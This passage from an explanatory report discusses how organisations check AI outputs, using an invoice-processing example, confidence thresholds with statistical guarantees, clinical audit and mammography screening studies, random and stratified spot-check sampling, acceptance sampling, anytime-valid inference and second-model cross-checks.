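To see what a different threshold would do, the company can plot a risk-coverage curve. For each possible threshold, the curve shows coverage against risk, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose the invoice company grades a random 1,000 records and gets these results:

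| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.0% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 2.2% |
| 0.95 | 80% | 1.4% |
| 0.97 | 60% | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 30% | 0.3% |

An uninformative score would give a flat line at 5%, because accepting fewer records wouldn't make the accepted ones more accurate. A perfect score would reach zero risk at 95% coverage. With time for 1,000 reviews a week, the company has to accept 90% of its records, and 2.2% of those will be wrong. If it can tolerate errors in only 1% of accepted records, it has to review between 20% and 40% of all records.

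Rescaling a score doesn't move the curve. With a coarse score, the company has fewer points on the curve to choose from, because no threshold can separate outputs that share a score.

Real curves often fall less steeply than the one above. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Without a threshold, 53% of its answers were wrong. A threshold on stated confidence let through 56% of the answers, and 32% of those were wrong. The threshold held back two-thirds of the wrong answers and 18% of the correct ones.

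### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

The curve comes from a sample, so it partly reflects luck. Picking the threshold that looks best increases the effect of luck, because a threshold is more likely to look good if the sample happened to contain few errors above it. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to allow for this. The paper uses uncertainty scores, where lower is better, so the steps below flip the direction to fit confidence scores.

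1. Choose a maximum error rate among accepted outputs, say 3%, and an acceptable chance that the procedure fails, say 5%. List the candidate thresholds before looking at any results.
2. Draw a random set of outputs, called the calibration set, and have people grade them.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted outputs, *n*, and the wrong ones among them, *k*. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate.
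4. Use the lowest threshold whose bound is no higher than the target. If there is none, the score can't support that target with the data available.

The bound in step 3 can be the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the error rate *U* at which a result as good as the observed one would be very unlikely:

P(*k* or fewer errors among *n* outputs, if the error rate is *U*) = *δ*/*K*

Here *δ* is the acceptable chance of failure and *K* is the number of candidate thresholds. Each threshold is another opportunity for a lucky sample to mislead the company, so the method divides the 5% among them. With five candidates, each gets 1%. These are the results for the same 1,000 graded invoices:

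| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 0.95 | 800 | 11 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.97 | 600 | 4 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The lowest threshold that qualifies is 0.95. The company would choose 0.90 if it used only the observed rates, but if the true error rate at that threshold were 3.7%, there would still be a 1% chance of seeing 20 errors or fewer, so the sample doesn't rule out a rate above 3%. The bound is higher at 0.99 than at 0.97, despite the lower observed rate, because it is calculated from half as many records.

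At a threshold of 0.95, the company would have to review 2,000 invoices a week, twice as many as it can. If it had graded more records at the start, 4,000 in all, and found errors in the same proportions, the bound at 0.90 would have been 2.9%, and it could have accepted 90% of its invoices. Grading that many would have taken all of its reviewers' time for four weeks.

Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(*K*/*δ*)/(2*n*)) to the observed rate. For the 800 invoices accepted at 0.95, this bound is 6.7% instead of 2.7%, and no threshold in the table would qualify. In their experiments with seven language models, the method kept error rates among accepted answers within the targets.

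The proof requires a list of thresholds fixed in advance and a bound computed at *δ*/*K*, but the algorithm printed in the paper tries every score in the calibration set and uses the full *δ* each time. Code copied from it wouldn't have the proven guarantee. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that another published method, Linear Expectation Constraints, can choose thresholds that miss their error target, and proposes a correction.

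If the company follows all the steps, it has at least a 95% chance of choosing a threshold at which, on average, no more than 3% of accepted records are wrong across future invoices like the ones it graded. The guarantee doesn't cover any single record, week or supplier, and the error rate in a given week can exceed 3% by chance. If one supplier accounts for 80 of the 8,000 records accepted each week and half of those 80 are wrong, they add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. The company could therefore meet its target and still pay that supplier incorrectly half the time. The guarantee also depends on accurate grading, and it no longer holds if the invoices or the model change.

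### The same accuracy with different amounts of review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a related procedure to compare 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. In each case, the agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answered "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous", and stated its confidence as a percentage.

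The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test it. They judged each system together with its reviewers:

reliability = coverage × accuracy of accepted audits + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' success rate

No clinicians took part. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of the audits right. A system qualified if the 95% lower confidence bound on reliability in the test half was at least 76%.

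| System | Accuracy alone | ROC-AUC | Sent to a person | Reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

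Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review to qualify because its stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The formula implies that about 84% of the audits accepted from Sonnet 5 were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (correlation −0.12), so an accuracy leaderboard would not help a buyer predict how much review a system needs.

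The share sent to a person is a rough measure, however, because it depends on which thresholds a system's scores make possible. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 and was equally accurate, yet it needed nearly twice as much review. The threshold chosen for it overshot the target by 11 percentage points. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence values, and none gave a threshold that worked, so it qualified only by sending every case to a person. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 also overshot, but Sonnet 5 needed less review and had higher reliability, so coarse scores don't account for its advantage.

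GLM-5.2 failed because its estimated reliability of 76.2%, though above the 76% target, left too little room for sampling error. To guard against such failures, the researchers had chosen every threshold so that reliability in the first half of the cases was at least five points above the target. Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin qualified in the second half, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

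A target of 76% would be very low for most clinical uses, since almost a quarter of the audits could be wrong. But the agents' confidence could not support a much higher target. At 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of the cases to a person. No threshold could achieve a success rate above 90%, because the researchers had assumed that rate for the reviewers.

### Routing by risk

A confidence gate routes work by how likely an output is to be wrong. An organisation can also route work by how likely a case is to be serious, as the largest trial of AI triage in breast cancer screening did. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

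The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans got each score. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that one radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. Radiologists saw the risk scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

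| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) found that AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and increased the number of cancers found. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the trial's criterion of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't show that the rate fell.

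This is strong evidence that a score can direct experts' time well, but not that people can safely skip low-scoring cases. A radiologist read every scan, and the score decided only whether a second radiologist did too. The trial also tested the routing and the marks together. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so removing second readings should, if anything, have lowered the number found. The marks and visible scores probably account for much of the gain.

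Routing scans by risk can give a different result from routing them by confidence. If the software puts the chance of cancer at 99%, both the risk and its confidence are high. A gate based only on confidence would accept that verdict without a person, whereas the Swedish design sent such scans to two radiologists. At 50%, the software is as unsure as it can be, and both approaches would send the scan to a person. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulates a mixture of the two approaches on past scans. The software clears only the scans it is confident are normal, and a radiologist reads both the uncertain and the suspicious ones.

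Chow's rule can account for both considerations, because *c* is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. Suppose a review takes 6 minutes, and a wrong record wastes one hour of the invoice company's time if it is for office supplies and ten hours if it is for a large construction contract. The thresholds are then 0.90 for office supplies and 0.99 for the construction contract, so a record that scores 0.95 would skip review if it were for office supplies but go to a reviewer if it were for the contract.

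### Three premises and their weak points

The argument for a confidence gate needs three premises:

- People correct the wrong outputs they receive.
- Future outputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.
- Wrong outputs tend to have lower scores than correct ones.

If all three hold, reviewing low-scoring outputs removes more errors per hour than reviewing outputs chosen at random, and the error rate among outputs above the threshold stays close to the measured rate.

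Reviewers do miss errors, and a later section looks at how many. Chow's rule can allow for this if someone measures it. Suppose that reviewers correct a share *r* of the wrong outputs they see and never spoil a correct one. A review then saves *r*(1 − *p*) on average, and the rule becomes:

accept if *p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*r*

With *c* at 0.1 and reviewers who catch only half of the errors, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Fewer reviews are worthwhile when reviewers are less reliable, although organisations may be inclined to send them more cases. In the clinical audits, Chatrath and colleagues calculated that, at the chosen thresholds, reviewers would have to get 68% of their cases right for Sonnet 5 to qualify and 81% for GPT-5.4. They warn that the cases sent to people may be harder than average, so a success rate measured on ordinary cases could overstate how well reviewers will do.

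Future outputs can stop resembling past ones even if the organisation changes nothing. Alves and Vermeersch found that answers above a fixed threshold were less accurate on new kinds of material. A software update can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the software used in the Swedish trial. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. The change was an improvement, but a hospital that kept its old threshold would have been sorting scans differently after the update.

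An organisation can respond by keeping the model version fixed and grading a new calibration set after every known change. Reviewers see only outputs that scored below the threshold, so they may miss the effects of changes nobody knew about, and someone has to sample outputs above the threshold as well.

The most serious objection to a confidence threshold is that it never sends confident errors to a person. Dey and colleagues found that a Qwen model's average confidence was 0.916 on one group of 510 answers, of which only 1.2% were correct. Cancer screening has a similar problem. Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies only 45% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings had received the top risk score, so more than half would have had a single reader under the trial's rules.

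Defenders of gating can reply that a statistical guarantee already counts confident errors. The calibration set is a random sample of all outputs, so it includes these errors in their usual proportion, and they raise the bound at every threshold that accepts them. If there are too many, no threshold qualifies, and the organisation learns that its score isn't good enough. The guarantee therefore holds even when wrong outputs have high scores, but the gate then saves less review.

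I think this reply succeeds for the overall error rate, but it leaves the individual errors where they are.

 

The same kind of confident error can recur every week without a reviewer seeing it. Such errors often share a cause, and a simple test can catch them once someone knows what to look for. In the Qwen example, the researchers searched graded answers for groups whose accuracy didn't match their scores, and answer length stood out. The model had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and all 20 of the long answers they inspected had hit it before reaching a conclusion. A rule that looked for answers of exactly 1,024 tokens flagged 498 answers, of which 99.2% were wrong. The rule needs no confidence score or reviewer, but the researchers found it only because they had graded answers that a gate would have accepted.

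## Spot-check sampling and what a sample proves

A spot check doesn't depend on confidence scores, so it also covers outputs that a confidence gate would accept. An organisation can use the results to estimate its total number of wrong outputs, including those nobody checked.

### Why the draw has to be random

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of the week's 10,000 invoices and find 50 errors. On their own, those results show only that the error rate for all 10,000 is between 0.5%, if the other 9,000 are all correct, and 90.5%, if they are all wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives limits of this kind for audits of language models. Only the way the reviewers chose the 1,000 can narrow the range. If every invoice was equally likely to be chosen, finding just 50 errors would be almost impossible if half the batch were wrong.

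Reviewers who pick invoices that look odd will overestimate the error rate. In the earlier example, the 1,000 most doubtful invoices contained 300 errors, so checking only those would suggest an error rate of 30% when the actual rate was 5%. Reviewers who pick short, tidy invoices to get through their quota will underestimate the rate.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows how much the choice of sample can affect measured accuracy. The study audits a program that flags AI answers containing unsupported claims, using another language model's verdicts as the reference. For one type of prompt, 67% of the flags were right in a sample weighted towards difficult answers, compared with 96% in a sample balanced across models and prompts. The second figure comes from only 24 flags, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

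People can't fix this by trying to choose without any pattern, which auditors call haphazard sampling. In *The effectiveness of increasing sample size*, Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001) asked 142 people to pick samples this way from two populations, and some items turned up too often. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001), the participants were accounting students choosing from inventory bins and vouchers, and the size and location of the items influenced their choices. Some experts had recommended doubling the sample to compensate, but larger samples made no significant difference in one population and only a minor one in the other.

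A computer should therefore make the draw. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) describes the physical equivalent, in which you number a chip for each item, mix the chips in a bowl and take some out. Making the draw repeatable also helps. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) used fixed seeds to draw its audit samples before anyone judged the code. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so anyone who has it can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody swapped out an awkward case.

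### How much a sample of a given size shows

If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* outputs is wrong, and the sample came from a batch of *N*, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √[(1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

If the company checks 1,000 of the 10,000 invoices and finds 50 errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. The company can be 95% confident that between 3.7% and 6.3% of the batch is wrong, or roughly 370 to 630 records. The 95% means that if the company drew many such samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true error rate.

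The batch size hardly affects the margin of error. A sample of 1,000 from ten million invoices would have a margin of 1.4 points, almost the same as for 10,000 invoices. The sample size matters more, but halving the margin takes about four times as many checks. With 250 checks, the margin is 2.7 points.

This formula is unreliable when a sample contains only a few errors, and it gives a margin of zero when there are none. For a sample with no errors, it is better to calculate how likely that result would be at a given error rate. If a share *p* of the outputs is wrong, the probability that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if 100 of the 10,000 invoices are wrong, the error rate is 1%, and the probability that 50 checks find no error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

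To say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 checks with no errors. That is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ, the probability of *n* clean checks at a 1% error rate, is 5% or less. As an approximation, after *n* clean checks the company can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
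| Fewer than 5% are wrong | 59 |
| Fewer than 1% are wrong | 299 |
| Fewer than 0.1% are wrong | 2,995 |
| Fewer than 0.01% are wrong | 29,956 |

These numbers apply only if the checks find no errors. To make the 1% claim after finding one error, the company has to plan for 473 checks from the start.

### Sampling by stratum

A plain random sample contains few examples of anything uncommon. If 500 of the 10,000 invoices are for construction work, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of them. The company can instead divide the batch into groups, called strata, and draw a random sample from each. It might group invoices by type, value or how much harm an error would do. It can also group them by ranges of confidence scores, as a later section explains.

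The company can check some strata more heavily than others, as long as it weights the results by the size of each stratum. If stratum *j* contains *N*ⱼ of the *N* invoices and has an error rate of *p*ⱼ in its sample, the estimate for the whole batch is:

overall error rate = Σ (*N*ⱼ/*N*) × *p*ⱼ

| Stratum | Invoices | Checked | Wrong | Error rate | Share of batch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
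| Standard | 8,000 | 400 | 12 | 3% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Foreign-language | 1,500 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Construction | 500 | 300 | 66 | 22% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 108 | | 100% | 5.0% |

Someone who forgot the weights would divide 108 by 1,000 and report an error rate of 10.8%, more than twice the correct estimate.

With the same 1,000 checks, the company now knows the error rate on construction invoices to within 3 points. A plain random sample would have included only about 50 of these invoices, giving a margin of about 11 points. The reviewers also catch 108 errors instead of about 50, because they check more of the invoices where errors are common. But the margin on the overall error rate rises slightly, from 1.3 to 1.4 points.

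The penalty can be much larger if the company divides its checks badly. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a multiple-choice benchmark for which they had all the answers. With 200 checks split equally among the strata, the estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 4.6 points. When they gave each stratum checks in proportion to its size, the typical error was 2.5 points. A plain random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than not using strata at all, because it put too many checks in strata that held few of the answers. Dodge and Romig recommended proportional samples in 1941 for batches whose quality might vary from one part to another. An organisation that wants separate figures for small, important strata can give them more than their proportional share, but it should keep most of its checks for the large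 strata if it also needs a precise overall rate.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Often the company only has to decide whether this week's records are good enough to go into the accounts. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out a procedure for this kind of decision, which they developed for telephone equipment:

1. Inspect a random sample of *n* items.
2. If the number of defects is no higher than a fixed acceptance number, *c*, accept the batch.
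3. Otherwise, inspect everything that remains.

Under any such plan, a lucky sample can lead the company to accept a bad batch, and an unlucky one can lead it to reject a good batch. Dodge and Romig called the chances of these mistakes the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. To calculate them, the company has to define "bad" and "good", for example as 6% wrong and 3% wrong.

An operating characteristic curve shows the probability that a sampling plan accepts a batch at each possible error rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that checks 52 items from a batch of 10,000 and accepts the batch if at most 3 of them have errors. The table gives points on that plan's curve and the average results if inspectors check every rejected batch in full and correct all the errors.

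| Error rate before checking | Chance of acceptance | Average error rate afterwards | Average number checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 1.0% | 70 |
| 3% | 93.0% | 2.8% | 753 |
| 5% | 73.9% | 3.7% | 2,655 |
| 8% | 39.4% | 3.2% | 6,083 |
| 12% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 8,854 |

The average error rate afterwards never rises above about 3.7%, because very bad batches nearly always fail and get a full inspection. This limit depends on having enough inspectors. The invoice company can do only 1,000 checks a week, but at its 5% error rate, the plan would require 52 checks in most weeks and all 10,000 in about one week out of four.

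The plan also distinguishes poorly between good and bad batches. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the customary risks as 5% for rejecting a good batch and 10% for accepting a bad one. If the company calls a 3% error rate good and a 6% error rate bad, it needs about 410 checks and an acceptance number of 18 to meet those risks. A week in which 5% of outputs are wrong would then pass about a third of the time.

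An acceptance number of zero, which means rejecting a batch if its sample contains any defects, can increase the total number of checks. Dodge and Romig's 1941 paper compares plans for batches of 1,000 items, of which 0.45% are normally defective. Each plan has a 10% risk of accepting a batch that is 3% defective, and inspectors check every item in a rejected batch. With a sample of 75 and no defects allowed, they reject 29% of normal batches and check 340 items per batch on average. With a sample of 170 and up to two defects allowed, they reject 4% and check 205. The larger sample reduces the total because it leads to fewer unnecessary full inspections.

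Acceptance sampling is still in use, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Use of Process Oriented AOQL and LTPD Sampling Plans* (2023) covers plans of the same kind. But one of its benefits may not carry over to AI bought from a vendor. Dodge and Romig expected the extra inspections to give the producer a reason to fix its process, because the producer paid for them. The invoice company pays its own reviewers, so its AI vendor has no such incentive unless their contract provides one.

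### Looking before the sample is complete

Extending a sample after finding an error raises the risk of a false claim. Suppose the company plans 299 checks to show that fewer than 1% of its records are wrong, and the reviewers find one error. One error in 473 checks would support the claim if the company had planned 473 from the start, but continuing to 473 now gives it a second chance to pass. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the company has a 5.0% chance of passing at 299 checks and another 2.6% chance of passing at 473, so its risk of making a false claim is 7.6% instead of the intended 5%. If it can also continue to 628 checks and pass with two errors, the risk rises to 9.3%.

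An ordinary confidence interval also becomes less reliable when someone checks it repeatedly as the sample grows. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at any one sample size, but the chance that it misses at least once across many checks is much higher, and people tend to stop when they see a result they like. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulates analysts who run a significance test after every observation and stop at the first significant result. Their false-alarm rate is more than double the intended rate by 10,000 observations, and in theory it approaches 100% if there is no limit on how much data they can collect.

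A confidence sequence fixes this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, researchers can watch the intervals as data arrive and stop whenever they like without losing that guarantee. However, the interval at any one sample size is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

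*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the e-value, the basic quantity in these methods, as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the claim under test is true. Suppose the company wants to test the claim that no more than 5% of its records are wrong. It starts with a stake of 1. After each check, it multiplies the stake by the probability of that result at a 10% error rate, divided by the probability at a 5% rate. A wrong record doubles the stake (0.10/0.05), and a correct one reduces it by about 5% (0.90/0.95).

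The bettor breaks even on average if exactly 5% of the records are wrong and tends to lose if fewer are. When the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. If reviewers find 8 errors in the first 50 invoices, the stake is about 26, so the company can reject the claim and stop sampling. To build a confidence sequence, the company would run a similar test against every possible error rate and keep the rates it hadn't rejected.

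*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives versions for a finite batch, in which each check also leaves fewer records unknown. *RiLACS* (2021) applies the idea to elections. Officials draw ballots at random and confirm that Alice beat Bob once the whole interval for Alice's share is above one half. The invoice company could release a week's records in the same way, once the whole interval for the error rate is below its limit. In a week with few errors, that could take far fewer than 1,000 checks.

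### Letting the results choose the next case

Betting methods also remain valid if the auditor uses earlier results to choose what to check next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an AI pipeline that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in each of 28 categories, such as housing and mental health, giving 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, ranging from 58% on whether a patient was a high priority to 100% on the date of last substance use. Agreement was below the researchers' 83% threshold in 11 categories.

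The researchers replayed the audit 40 times on this data, revealing up to 400 of the experts' annotations one by one. After 20 random cases, an automated auditor tried to predict where the pipeline would be wrong and used those predictions to choose its next cases. It bet against the claim that the pipeline was at least 83% accurate on every subgroup that made up 5% or more of the cases. The auditor learned to sample weak categories more often; the rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84. With the best betting method, the auditor detected the accuracy shortfall more often and with fewer checks than sampling plans fixed in advance, except one that used prior knowledge of which categories were weak.

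An adaptive audit can show that a weak spot exists, but it can't estimate average accuracy because its sample is weighted toward hard cases. A pass means only that this auditor didn't find a weak spot. In tests with simulated failures, poor sampling plans often passed systems that had one. The clinical audit was a replay that counted an output as correct if it matched an expert's annotation. With 81 notes per category, the margin of error on an accuracy near 83% is about 8 points, so a few of the 11 categories might have been above the threshold in a larger set of notes.

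The invoice company could reasonably draw most of its sample at random to measure the error rate, and use the rest to search for weak spots. It should keep the two sets of results separate.

### What has to hold

A sample supports a conclusion about the unchecked outputs if the draw was random and the reviewers' verdicts are correct. The conclusion applies to future outputs only if the process that produces them is also stable. Sampling is worthwhile only if someone acts on the result.

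A random sample can stop being random if reviewers skip some of the items drawn. Suppose they set aside 40 of the 1,000 sampled invoices because the scans are hard to read, and find 50 errors among the other 960. The error rate in the full sample could be anywhere from 5% to 9%. Replacing the 40 with easier invoices would hide the problem, since the AI system probably makes more errors on bad scans. A sample of the system's outputs will also miss any invoices it failed to process.

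Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect. If the company's reviewers miss one error in five, they will measure a 5% error rate as 4%, and a larger sample will only make the company more confident in the wrong number. Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as an error. In the audit of power-system code, the researchers settled on their definition before the formal review began, and two engineers reviewed the code independently.

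A random sample of last week's invoices describes that batch even if the model changed on Wednesday, although an average over both versions may not be very useful. Applying the same figure to next week's invoices is riskier because AI systems' performance can swing over time, as Hom points out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' model assigned a smaller share of codes after the classification system changed.

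The remedy is to keep sampling, but small samples are slow to reveal a change. Suppose the company checks 100 random invoices a week and investigates if it finds 10 or more errors. At the usual 5% error rate, it would have a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the error rate doubled to 10%, it would have only a 55% chance of noticing in the first week. Checking 300 invoices a week and investigating at 23 or more errors would raise that chance to about 93%, with a similar false-alarm rate.

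The last condition is the easiest to neglect. Measuring the error rate still leaves about 450 of the 500 wrong records in the accounts. Dodge and Romig's procedure deals with this by requiring a full inspection whenever a batch fails. A company that can't do that needs another response, such as holding back payments, running the invoices through a different model or looking for a shared cause among the errors it found. If all 66 errors on construction invoices came from one supplier's new layout, someone could find and correct every invoice with that layout. The company should decide how it will respond to each possible result before drawing the sample, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain away a bad one.

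### Errors too rare to sample

A misspelt supplier name and a million-dollar payment to the wrong account each count as one error in an error rate. Suppose one invoice in 10,000, or one a week, has a serious error like the second. A weekly random sample of 1,000 invoices has a 10% chance of including it. Over 30 weeks, the reviewers would catch about three of these errors and miss about 27. Even if they found none, their 30,000 checks would only just support the claim that fewer than one invoice in 10,000 has such an error.

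Stratified sampling helps if the company knows where a catastrophic error could occur. If only 20 invoices a week are large enough for an error to do serious damage, reviewers can check all 20 and use their remaining 980 checks for the sample. Dodge and Romig noted that sampling may not be suitable for vitally important characteristics when full inspection is feasible. An adaptive audit can help if errors cluster in a sizeable group, but it is unlikely to find an isolated error.

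If any of the 10,000 records could contain a catastrophic error, every record needs a check, and the company doesn't have enough people to do that. A program can compare each bank account number with the one on file for the supplier. Catching errors that no such rule can detect would require reading and judging all 10,000 invoices, which in practice means using another AI model.

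## Second-model checks and what they catch

Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that UK business leaders use one AI tool to check another, based on a survey by the market research company GWI. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. In the *Work AI Index* from Glean, a company that sells workplace AI, 60% of US workers rerun a prompt through several tools because the first output wasn't good enough. This doesn't verify the output, because a worker can stop at the first answer that sounds right without checking it.

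### Four ways to use a second model

Suppose one of the company's invoices is dated 3 March, with a delivery date of 10 March, 30-day payment terms and a due date of 2 April. The first model records 10 March as the invoice date. A second model could catch this error in four ways, each of which can miss certain kinds of errors.

The second model could redo the task, extracting the fields from the same scan with the same instructions but without seeing the first model's record. A program then compares the two records. If the second model reads the date as 3 March and the first model recorded a different date, the invoice goes to a person, who still has to work out which model was right. This check cannot catch an error that both models make in the same way, or a mistake that the supplier made on the invoice itself.

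The second model could review the finished output and list what it thinks is wrong, where and why. This suits code and reports, since two independent attempts at a report would differ in almost every sentence. But a reviewer that sees only the finished record has no basis for objecting to a wrong date that looks plausible. It also can't tell whether the output follows a request it never received, and an empty list of defects doesn't prove that it checked every field.

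A second model can split an output into separate claims, find the relevant source passage for each and decide whether the passage supports it. Suppose a record taken from an invoice has the delivery date, 10 March, in the wrong field. A model that looks only for the date would find it on the invoice and pass the record, while one that also checks the label would see "delivery" and catch the error. Neither would notice a discount missing from the record, because the record makes no claim about it. Claims that repeat errors in the source also pass.

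Finally, the second model could look for contradictions by collecting statements about the same thing and testing whether they can all be true. If a record gives a date of 10 March, a 30-day term and a due date of 2 April, at least one of the three values is wrong, because thirty days after 10 March is 9 April. The test doesn't need the scan, but it doesn't show which value is wrong. If the first model had recorded the due date as 9 April, the record would be consistent and the test would miss any error in it.

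### Redoing the task and comparing answers

Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, measures how well the first of these checks works when software must decide whether to act on an answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. The main model answers with its randomness turned off. This answer is the anchor, and later steps never replace it.
2. One or two further answers come by a different route. Either the same model answers an altered prompt, or a model from another company answers the original one. The altered prompts reverse the order of multiple-choice options, for example, or ask for the equations before the result of a mathematics problem.
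3. A short program compares a single field, such as the final number, across the answers.
4. If all the answers are readable and agree, the software acts on the anchor. Anything else goes to a person.

Chejarla tested this with eight open models on 6,000 questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and trivia. The anchors were wrong 23.6% of the time. The table shows the results when software accepted only answers on which every call agreed.

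| Answers compared | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor and a random sample from the same model | 84.0% | 13.6% | 51.7% |
| Anchor and a different model | 76.2% | 7.7% | 75.2% |
| Anchor, altered prompt and a different model | 70.1% | 5.4% | 84.0% |
| Five random samples from the same model | 72.5% | 7.9% | 75.2% |
| Ten random samples from the same model | 67.6% | 6.3% | 81.0% |

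Comparing two answers from different models caught as many errors as comparing five from the same model, and required sending fewer questions to a person. When an anchor answer was wrong, a randomly sampled answer from the same model repeated the error 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 19% to 44% for an answer from a different model.

With three calls, the software still acted on 16% of the errors. About two-thirds of the answers it sent to a person were wrong, which is a good yield, but partly because these models failed often. On one set of school mathematics problems, the anchors were right 95% of the time, the same rate as the invoice company's records. A different model repeated 32% of the wrong answers to those problems and agreed with 97% of the right ones. At those rates, redoing all 10,000 invoices with a second model would flag 340 of the 500 wrong records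 and 285 correct ones, and miss the other 160 errors.

Disagreement is a reason to review a record, but it doesn't prove the anchor wrong. The anchor was wrong 45% of the time when one check agreed with it and the other didn't, and 79% of the time when both checks agreed on a different answer. If the company let the majority overrule the anchor automatically, it would replace some correct records with wrong ones, although a vote among the three answers was slightly more accurate overall (77.9%, compared with 76.4% for the anchor).

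The three-call procedure detected errors about as well as a rival method that measures semantic entropy over three or five samples from two models. Its advantage is that it stores every answer and the version of the comparison rule, so an auditor can later reproduce the decision exactly from this record. But when Chejarla reran the model calls, the decision to accept or escalate changed for 5.2% of the questions.

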